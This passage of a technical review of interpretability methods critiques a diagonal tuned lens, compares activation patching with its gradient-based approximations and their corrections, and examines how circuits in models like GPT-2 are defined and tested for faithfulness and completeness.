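The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, which is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix. He chose $s_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the squared distance between $\hat h_\ell$ and the final layer's activations. He trained on about 8,200 activations per layer, all from prompts for his twelve tasks.

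At width 4,096, this map has 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 parameters per layer, while a full translator has 4,096² + 4,096, or about 16.8 million. Released files confirm that the original lenses use full translators. levmckinney's *Lens Migration*, a collection of trained lenses on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes one for a Pythia model with that width and 32 layers. That lens takes up 2.15 gigabytes, the size of 32 full translators at four bytes per parameter. Diagonal ones would take up about one megabyte.

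The documentation for the original *Tuned Lens* library, from FAR and EleutherAI, explains that a translator is necessary because representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer". A diagonal map can shift representations and stretch them along the coordinate axes, but it can't rotate them.

Suppose the final layer has two independent coordinates, $(x, y)$, each either 1 or −1. The unembedding uses only $x$ and produces "hot" for 1 and "cold" for −1. An earlier layer holds the same information rotated by 90 degrees, as $(-y, x)$.

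| Word | Final layer | Earlier layer | After the best diagonal map | After a full map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| hot | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| cold | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| cold | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The full map only has to turn the activations back:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

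The diagonal map can compute its first coordinate only from $-y$, which carries no information about $x$. Setting everything to zero gives the smallest squared error, so the word is lost even though the earlier layer encodes it perfectly.

Smaller rotations cause less error. In the same setting, after a rotation by $\theta$, the best scale is $\cos\theta$ and the diagonal map leaves $\sin^2\theta$ of the variance unexplained, which is 3 per cent at 10 degrees and 75 per cent at 60. How much the restriction matters therefore depends on how much a real model's coordinates mix between layers.

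Nadaf reports that the diagonal correction reduced the squared error by an average of 24.9 per cent in Mistral, 10.8 per cent in Llama and 2.8 per cent in Gemma. He infers from the last figure that Gemma's activations are already nearly in the unembedding's frame. But a small reduction only means that rescaling and shifting each coordinate separately doesn't help much. If later layers just added the second coordinate to the first, and the two were uncorrelated, the best diagonal map wouldn't reduce the error at all, while a full map would eliminate it.

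The change of loss may matter as much as the change from a full matrix to a diagonal one. Squared error penalises misses equally in every direction, including directions that hardly affect the prediction. On five of the six models, correct answers were slightly harder to find with Nadaf's lens than with the plain logit lens, and the layers with the largest corrections tended to lose the most. Nadaf attributes this to the objective, suggesting that it favours high-variance directions over the weak signal of the answer. If so, even a full matrix might fail when trained this way.

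### The gaps between steering and decoding

Nadaf compared steering with decoding on 72 combinations of task and model. He counted an answer as decodable if, at some layer, it was among the logit lens's ten highest-scoring tokens at least 10 per cent of the time. Steering and decoding both worked in 58 combinations. Only steering worked in ten, and only decoding worked in three. He had expected decoding without steering to be the common case.

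He then tried two stronger decoders on the gaps: the diagonal lens, and a small nonlinear network trained to predict the correct answer from the activations, with a control for memorised labels.

| Decoder | What it learns | Trained to match | Gaps closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal lens | A scale and a shift per coordinate | Final activations | 1 of 14 |
| Full tuned lens | A matrix and a shift | The model's final prediction | Not tested |
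| Nonlinear probe | A two-layer network | Correct answers | 5 of 10 |

The totals differ because the diagonal test started from a different count of gaps. At least one of the extra cases is reversing the sentiment of a phrase, a task the main comparison scored differently. The diagonal lens closed only one gap, and it was borderline. On the instruction-tuned Llama, the score for naming a word's first letter rose from 4.7 to 12.8 per cent.

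The probe did far better on some of the same problems. For first letters on the instruction-tuned Gemma, both lenses scored 8.1 per cent and the probe scored 91.2. Nadaf describes the answers in the five closed cases as nonlinearly encoded, but his results don't establish that. He went from a map with a few thousand parameters to a network with over 100 million (in the Llama version) without trying a full linear map, and a rotation might be enough to read some of those five answers.

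The probe may have failed on the other five because it had little data and often memorised it, so its failure doesn't show that the answers are absent. On plurals in the base Gemma model, the logit lens found the answer 80 per cent of the time, while the probe never found it despite having more capacity.

There are also reasons to think a full tuned lens would leave many of the gaps open. The most striking gap is in naming capitals with the base Llama model. With the best prompt template, steering gave the right capital 88 per cent of the time, but neither the logit lens nor the diagonal lens scored above 5.6 per cent at any layer. Both lenses were applied to unsteered prompts, on which the model named the capital only 8 per cent of the time. The original loss trains a lens to reproduce the model's final prediction, so if that prediction lacks the answer, a perfect lens will usually lack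 it too. The exception would be a model that has the answer in its middle layers and then loses it, which Belrose and colleagues observed when prompts contained wrong examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the related point that the tuned lens shows what a model is likely to predict more than what it is computing, and skips over intermediate steps even more than the logit lens does.

The readings from steered prompts are harder to explain. With the vector added, the logit lens still showed the capital at most 7.8 per cent of the time at any later layer. If those layers include the last one, the lens there is the model's own output step, so it should show the steered model's answers. One possible explanation for the gap is that the steered model could generate up to five tokens, while the lens was checked only for the first token of the answer. Using a different lens, whether full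 or diagonal, would not remove any part of the gap that comes from this difference in scoring.

### Other restricted lenses

Other papers have made the translator smaller, usually with a low-rank update, which replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) gives its version a new name, OmniLens, and compares it with the full-rank tuned lens. At rank 64, OmniLens had 16.7 per cent as many weights as the full lens, and at the final layer the two agreed on the top token 88.8 per cent of the time.

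*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly and checks whether the lens's capacity affects its results. In a test with one random seed, an unrestricted map recovered up to 2.1 bits more about an attribute than a rank-16 update, but the depth at which the information became readable moved by at most 0.23 layers. So the restriction could affect claims about how much information is present while hardly affecting claims about when it appears. Unlike diagonal maps, low-rank updates can mix coordinates, so neither paper shows how much a diagonal restriction would weaken the lens.

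*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses the original team's full translators for a different purpose. It converts activations from different layers into more similar coordinates before passing them to a sparse autoencoder, and then inverts the conversion. It keeps the name, which still fits because the translators correct for rotation.

### Whether saying "diagonal" is enough

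Nadaf is open about the simplification. He calls the method "a diagonal tuned lens" in the abstract, repeats the qualifier in the closing section, and gives the training procedure in an appendix, where he names off-diagonal rotations as a next step. He also added the nonlinear probe as a stronger test and reported that it closed half the gaps.

Nadaf defends the diagonal map as conservative, arguing that because it can't rotate the activations, its failure is a stronger negative result than the failure of a map that can. This seems backwards. A weak decoder is the cautious choice for showing that information is present, because success can't easily be credited to the decoder. But Nadaf wants to show that information is absent, or at least unreadable, and a weak decoder makes that result easier to get.

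His other defence is that scaling and offset are the main source of mismatch between layers, and he cites Belrose and colleagues for this. They found a few coordinates with very large variance, which rescaling might help with. But when they removed those coordinates in Pythia 12B, the activations still drifted steadily from layer to layer. They also introduced the matrix as a change of basis.

The paper also drops the qualifier when it states its conclusions. The results section says that "the tuned lens also fails to decode the correct answer", and the abstract says that the gap "is not representational dialect". The paper defines a dialect as "a rotated or scaled coordinate frame", so the conclusion covers rotations, which the test couldn't correct. Stating the restriction lets someone repeat the experiment, but it doesn't support that conclusion or warn a reader who doesn't know what "diagonal"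 rules out. The experiment supports only the claim that rescaling and shifting the coordinates, when fitted by squared error, leaves nearly all the gaps open.

A full test would probably be feasible. It would need general text, because 8,200 activations are far too few to fit 16.8 million parameters. But Belrose and colleagues could train a complete set of translators for a model in under an hour on eight graphics processors, and Nadaf's project used about 250 processor-hours in all.

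## Activation patching and its faster approximations

Activation patching also has a faster approximation, but this one was given its own name. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component a researcher wants to test, while attribution patching estimates the effects of all the components together from one gradient calculation. Nanda introduced the technique in *Attribution Patching* and asked readers to note "the very similar but different names".

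The exact method already came in several versions, and they don't all answer the same question.

### Where the replacement value comes from

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020) studied gender bias by intervening on single neurons and attention heads, treating them as mediators between a model's input and output. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) intervened on a BERT-based model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and concluded that the model partly implements an algorithm for word meaning and negation. In this line of work, the value that replaces an activation comes from running the model on a second ordinary input.

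Causal tracing, a method from Meng and colleagues, uses random noise. It appears in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), and *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes its three runs. In the first, the model reads an intact prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". In the second, researchers add noise to the input vectors for the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the activation at one token and one layer from the intact run. If "Paris" becomes likely again, that activation was enough to bring the answer back. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls facts mainly in the middle perceptron layers, at the last token of the subject.

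"Causal tracing" has since become nearly synonymous with "activation patching". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists it with "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" as other names for the technique. So readers can no longer tell from the name whether a study used noise or a second prompt.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared noise with matched prompts, which swap the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". The experiments used 145 pairs of prompts on GPT-2 XL and restored several neighbouring perceptron layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which nearly vanished with matched prompts. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

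Zhang and Nanda then tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which attention heads take part. Under all three output metrics they tried, Zhang and Nanda found different sets of heads with noise than with matched prompts. When they measured the probability of the right name, matched prompts identified three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but neither of the two that detect the repetition. Noise identified two of the first group and one of the second.

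Both methods detected only heads in the known circuit, but noise seems to disrupt the model's normal workings. On intact prompts, the heads that copy out the answer put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on that name and 0.21 on the other, while with matched prompts they kept the usual pattern with the names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda recommend matched prompts where possible, although they don't dismiss results from noise. On some arithmetic tasks, matched prompts gave the sharper peak.

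### Which prompt, which direction, which metric

The choice of the second prompt can also change what patching tests. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching missed most of the three heads that copy out the answer, but when they changed the first two names instead, almost every technique found all three. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, similarly notes that if the second prompt contains a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. No pair of IOI prompts can show how the model recognises that it should produce a name, because both prompts call for one.

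The direction of patching also affects what it tests. Copying an activation from the intact run into the corrupted one, as Todd and colleagues did, tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the answer depends on the activation. An activation may pass the first test and fail the second because networks can have redundant pathways.

The choice of metric can make activation patching miss a component entirely. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original name had an average probability of only 0.03. Probability can't fall below zero, so even a very harmful head could lower that average by no more than 0.03. One head known to hurt performance scored −0.022 and missed the cutoff of about −0.027. The difference between the two names' logits has no such floor, and that metric did detect the head.

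All of these choices keep the intervention, so they all still support the claim that a component affects the output. But that claim is always relative to a particular contrast, which the term "activation patching" doesn't specify.

### Patching a single direction

Researchers sometimes replace only part of an activation, usually its component along one direction $v$ of length 1. To patch from input $A$ into input $B$, they compute

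$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v^\top a_A - v^\top a_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that patching can succeed along a direction the model doesn't use. Their toy network copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$ and the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries the input to the output.

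Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, which no input to this network produces, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the same as the output for an input of 5, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The patch switched on the second unit using information from the first.

Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion and report cases of it in GPT-2, on IOI and on factual recall. They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a common way of editing facts in a model's weights. This could explain why such edits can work even at layers that don't seem to store the fact. It also weakens one piece of support for causal tracing, because Meng and colleagues had used the method to identify layers and taken successful edits there as confirmation.

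*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that the next weights map to zero and patching along the remainder. If most of the effect disappears, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply this test to $(0, 0, 1)$, the third unit's own direction. The remainder is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along it moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test seems to reject a direction that both sides regard as correct.

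This counterexample depends on not rescaling the remainder, which has a length of about 0.45, to the length of 1 that the patching formula assumes. With rescaling, the patch gives hidden values of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, so the correct direction passes. The reply notes in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues do rescale, but wrongly predicts that this makes matters worse. The suspicious direction also passes, because its remainder points the same way. This toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

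Wu and colleagues' other arguments don't depend on that calculation. They point out that real activations nearly always vary in ways that later weights ignore, so some overlap is normal. They also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the directions that Makelov and colleagues trained in perceptron layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2 per cent of the time, on a task where the model scores 91.6 per cent. Makelov and colleagues relied on a more sensitive measure, the shift in the logit difference.

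The two sides disagree mainly about whether a successful patch reveals structure that was already in the network or creates it. Patching a whole component gives it a value that it takes on some input, but patching along one direction may not, so the claim that the model uses the direction needs separate evidence. Makelov and colleagues provide such evidence for a direction in the residual stream, at a location that earlier work on the IOI heads had suggested.

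### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Exact patching quickly becomes expensive. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a straight-line estimate:

$$\hat I = (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

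Here $a$ is the activation in the original run, $a'$ is its replacement, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the output metric. The gradient is taken at $a$. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speed-up for testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

He presented the technique as a way of generating hypotheses. He wrote that it should work fairly well for small activations, such as head outputs, and badly for a whole residual stream. Researchers could then check the highest-scoring components with exact patching. That check catches components that only look important, but it misses important ones with low gradient-based scores.

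A sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, shows how this can happen. It rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the output is $\sigma(x)$ and a patch moves the activation $x$ from 8 to 0. The true change is

$$\sigma(0) - \sigma(8) \approx 0.5 - 0.9997 \approx -0.50$$

while the gradient at 8 predicts

$$(0 - 8) \times \sigma'(8) \approx -8 \times 0.000335 \approx -0.003$$

The estimate is almost 190 times too small. Patching in the opposite direction, from 0 to 8, makes the estimate too large. The gradient at 0 is 0.25, so the predicted change is +2.0, which is four times the true change and more than a sigmoid's output can ever change.

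Kramár and colleagues found this failure in practice. An attention head weights earlier tokens by how well their "key" vectors match its "query" vector. When only one key changes, the attention weight on that token is a sigmoid of the match. If the head already puts almost all its attention on one token, the gradient is close to zero. In Pythia-12B, many of the important components that attribution patching missed were queries and keys in this situation.

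### How the repairs treat the flat gradient

AtP\*, the improved version by Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This fully solves the example if the sigmoid is an attention weight, but doesn't help if the sigmoid comes later.

AtP\* also addresses a second failure, in which a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose they are +1.00 and −0.90. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01 instead of 0.10. AtP\* therefore blocks the gradient through each layer in turn and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components to set a statistical limit on the size of any effect they missed.

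Another line of work scores the connections between components, called edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching, or EAP, and judged it by how well it recovered known circuits. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, added integrated gradients to make EAP-IG. Instead of one gradient, EAP-IG averages the gradients at $m$ blends of the original input $s$ and the corrupted input $s'$. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, whose activations from $u$ are $z_u$ and $z'_u$, the score is

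$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

Hanna and colleagues use five blends. If the blends move the activation evenly from 0 to 8, most of the gradients are still tiny, but those near the steep part of the curve are large enough to make the estimate usable.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a term for curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes. The term can be applied in one step, or the patch can be divided into several steps. The table shows each method's result on the sigmoid example.

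| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −0.50 |
| Attribution patching | −0.003 |
| AtP\*, if the sigmoid is an attention weight | −0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | −0.30 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | −0.48 |
| Curvature correction, 1 step | −0.013 |
| Curvature correction, 5 steps | −0.48 |

One curvature step hardly helps because the curve is still nearly flat at 8. Zhang and Wang saw something similar on one real task, IOI with Pythia-410M, where a single step raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent and five steps brought it down to 18.

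Zhang and Wang measured error on the five heads or neurons with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The error depends heavily on the task. For GPT-2 on IOI, attribution patching was off by 18 per cent, and five curvature steps cut this to 3 per cent. For Gemma-2-9B on factual recall, the error was 61 per cent and fell only to 57 per cent. One GPT-2 head ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by gradient, which could easily keep it off a researcher's shortlist. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network's response after the patched component. If they are right, AtP\*'s repair to attention weights addresses only part of the error, although their error table doesn't include AtP\*.

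Researchers have continued to publish corrections, each under a new name. *RelP* (2025) replaces gradients with relevance scores and comes closer to exact patching, particularly on residual streams and perceptron outputs, where Nanda had expected problems. Guided-AP, which Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) introduced in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, uses the fact that many errors on one prompt have the same sign. It patches a small sample exactly and shifts the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, its average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when the same time was spent checking the largest estimates.

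### Approximations that beat the exact method

An estimate can be useful without being close to the quantity it estimates. Hanna and colleagues built circuits in GPT-2 Small from exact, EAP and EAP-IG scores. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour it keeps when they corrupt everything outside it. On IOI, exact patching reached a faithfulness above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for both approximations. On a task of naming a word's category, one version of EAP-IG reached full faithfulness, while exact patching fell short of it and EAP got about halfway.

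Yet EAP-IG's ranking of all edges agreed less well with exact patching than EAP's did. It agreed better only on the top fifty or so edges, which matter most for building a circuit.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark allows a broader comparison. It calculates faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

where $m$ is the difference between two answers' logits. One of its scores averages $f$ over circuits of many sizes, so higher is better and 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer as strongly as the model does, on average. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report this score for the original methods and for new entries. Their table gives results for exact edge patching in three settings:

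| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Ensemble of four methods | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

EAP-IG scores higher than exact patching in both Qwen settings, and the ensemble, which averages three gradient methods and a method that learns which edges to prune, scores highest in every setting. Approximations can score higher even though exact patching is by definition correct for each single edge, because exact patching tests one edge at a time and can miss how edges work together. The score also rises when a method leaves out edges that hurt performance, so it can exceed 1.

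The benchmark's other score measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, where 0 is best and random circuits score about 0.74. Integrated gradients improve this score in some settings but not others. For Qwen on IOI, they reduce it from 0.15 to 0.02 or less, depending on the version. For Llama-3.1 on the harder set of school science questions, plain EAP scores 0.18 and the two versions with integrated gradients score 0.22 and 0.37. The replacement value can matter more than the choice of gradient method. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP scores 0.03 with values from matched prompts and 0.29 with average values.

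### Whether the separate name has held

Syed, Kramár, Hanna, Arad and their colleagues all use "attribution" for scores that come from gradients and reserve "activation patching" for the exact intervention. This let researchers measure the gap between the two and publish fixes without confusion over which one they meant. Their usage is only weak evidence that the names have stayed distinct everywhere, because they specialize in studying the approximation. Papers that use gradient scores for other purposes are more likely to present them as patching results, so a proper test would have to survey those papers.

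Some papers distinguish attribution patching from activation patching by name but still credit it with results that require intervention. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, correctly describes attribution patching as a gradient-based approximation, then says that it makes it possible "to find the circuit" in two forward passes and one backward pass, although those passes only produce a list of candidates. Arad and colleagues introduce attribution patching as one of the methods that can identify the components "necessary" for a behaviour. A gradient can't establish necessity, but their shared task does test every submitted circuit by intervention. Zhang and Wang observe that researchers often use localisation scores to support claims about circuits.

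The exact method's name, "activation patching", has also drifted to cover steering. *PatchBench* (2026) evaluates four "activation patching methods", including AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, but all four are steering methods. It tests them on prompts that each model had failed on and checks for collateral damage, so "patching" seems to mean something closer to a software fix. This use has some precedent, since Mueller and colleagues note in the benchmark paper that the term can cover noise, zeros and steering as well as values from a second input. But repairing a model's behaviour provides no evidence about which component caused the failure.

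Nanda recommends checking the highest-scoring components with exact activation patching, as do Kramár and colleagues. This would justify a causal claim about each component. But Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates of separate effects don't imply that the components reproduce the behaviour together, so the check wouldn't justify calling them a circuit.

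## Circuits: tested subgraphs and lists of components

A circuit originally meant a part of a network that researchers could read. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described InceptionV1, an image classifier, in terms of features and the weights that connect them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron. A circuit is a subgraph of the network made up of features and the weighted connections between them.

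Their clearest example is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. These neurons get much of their input from simpler curve detectors earlier in the network, through 5 × 5 grids of weights. When an early and a late detector respond to similar angles, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the late neuron fires when small pieces of curve line up. When the angles are opposed, the weights are negative.

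Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. They also say that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. But their glossary defines a circuit simply as a subgraph, without requiring either test. Their evidence that a circuit is an algorithm the network runs came from their work on the weights, so a subgraph can meet the definition without any such evidence.

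### Three tests for a circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used "circuit" for a subgraph "responsible for some behavior" whose nodes are attention heads at particular token positions. They point out that this definition is coarser than that of Olah and colleagues. It also requires different evidence, because a head is too complicated to read its function from a small grid of weights.

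The behaviour was IOI, the task from the previous section in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. GPT-2 Small prefers the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the network. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

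| Class | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the repeated name to the token after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that a name has already occurred and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Do the same by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
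| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers are gone |

They tested many of these roles separately. For example, they patched in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from prompts that signalled a different position for the repeated name. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer, and the reduction was at least 88 per cent as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the names differed but the positions stayed the same, the effect was less than 8 per cent of that size. These heads therefore pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself.

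They also tested the circuit as a whole. Let $F(C)$ be the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names when the researchers knock out every head outside circuit $C$. To knock out a head, they replace its output with its average over prompts that contain three unrelated names. Let $M$ be the full model, for which $F(M) = 3.56$. They measured *faithfulness*, which the previous section defined, as a gap that should be small:

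$$\lvert F(M) - F(C) \rvert$$

*Completeness* requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this gap should also be small:

$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

*Minimality* requires every head to contribute something. For each head $v$ there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

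$$\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$$

Suppose a model has two parallel paths, and the logit difference is 3 if either works and 0 if neither does. A circuit that contains only the first path is perfectly faithful, because it scores 3, the same as the model. But it is incomplete, because if we remove the first path from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 3. A circuit with both paths is complete. It is also minimal. Removing a head from the first path changes nothing while the second path works, but it takes the score from 3 to 0 when $K$, the set of components already removed, includes the second path.

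The IOI circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's performance, a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit was weakest on completeness. The gaps were small when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but reached 3.09 when they searched for the worst subsets.

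A simpler circuit, which omitted the backup and negative name movers and some other heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so it matched the model better than the full circuit did. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was clearly less complete, although the search for the worst subsets found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Someone who checked only faithfulness would have preferred the simpler circuit and missed the backup heads.

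### Results with fewer tests

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the most time-consuming step with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network, $G$, works backwards from the output, and tries removing each edge from the current subgraph $H$. It discards an edge $e$ if

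$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

ACDC removes an edge if doing so moves the subgraph's predictions away from the model's by less than a threshold $\tau$. It kept 68 of the 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

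ACDC tests faithfulness as it goes, but it doesn't test completeness. In the model with two parallel paths, it would discard the first path it reached, because the other would still give the answer, and then keep the second. The resulting circuit would be faithful but incomplete, and the search order would determine which path it contained. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case, and describe ACDC as "not robust".

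ACDC also doesn't explain what the remaining heads do. Conmy and colleagues say that this work comes afterwards, but they already call the subgraph a circuit: "After successfully isolating a subgraph, one has found a circuit". A later review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), goes further and credits ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits" for IOI and for the task with years. Finding every type of component doesn't mean finding every component, and neither establishes completeness as Wang and colleagues define it.

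A ranked list of heads leaves out more, because it doesn't show which connections between heads matter or whether the top heads can produce the behaviour together. One method that Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC estimates each head's importance from gradients and keeps the top $k$. The list has no edges, so they added every edge between two important heads to compare it with ACDC's output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) observe in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that two heads can each be important while the connection between them isn't.

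Ranking edges instead of heads doesn't guarantee a working circuit either, because the highest-scoring edges may not join up. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG, the gradient method from the previous section, on a task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt. In the three largest of their five Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79 to 99 per cent. EAP-IG does much better on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, so a ranking can yield a good circuit, but researchers have to run the subgraph to find out whether it has.

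Other papers require only one kind of test. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph that is "sufficient to produce a target behavior" and cites Olah and colleagues, whose definition doesn't include sufficiency and whose evidence came from reading and rebuilding weights. A faithfulness test roughly measures sufficiency, so a subgraph can meet this definition even if it omits a backup path and nobody knows what its parts do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses an even weaker definition, under which a circuit is any subgraph whose nodes are components or features, much as in the 2020 glossary. That causes no trouble if a paper then reports its tests, but a random subgraph would also meet the definition.

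### What a faithfulness score depends on

Most of these versions keep the ablation test, in which researchers remove the contribution of part of a model to see what happens, but studies run this test differently. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that researchers make when they ablate, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to put in their place, and whether to treat token positions separately. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same six choices.

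Miller and colleagues then varied how they tested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit's edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which gave the score of 87 per cent. Ablating edges gave much higher scores. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges and also respected the circuit's token positions, which is the closest match to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100 per cent. A score that high is a bad sign because the circuit should reproduce the model's preference for the right name, not exaggerate it. Ablating at every token position consistently lowered the scores.

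Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives

$$\frac{(3+2)/2}{(4+1)/2} = 100\%$$

while taking the percentages first gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{2}{1}\right) = 137.5\%$$

Wang and colleagues averaged results across prompts before calculating the IOI circuit's score as a percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging raised the score substantially. Averaging first can also hide large errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent.

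Miller and colleagues argue that these are more than measurement problems, because no correct circuit exists independently of the test used to find it. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. At each position it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's value with one from another input therefore changes nothing, which makes the edge seem unnecessary, but setting the value to zero destroys the position information and makes the edge seem essential.

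Conmy and colleagues took the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct answer, but searched for it by swapping in values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, ACDC and the two methods Conmy and colleagues had compared it with all recovered the circuit perfectly. Whether an edge belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task, and the choice of ablation determines whether it does, even if the researchers never consider the question.

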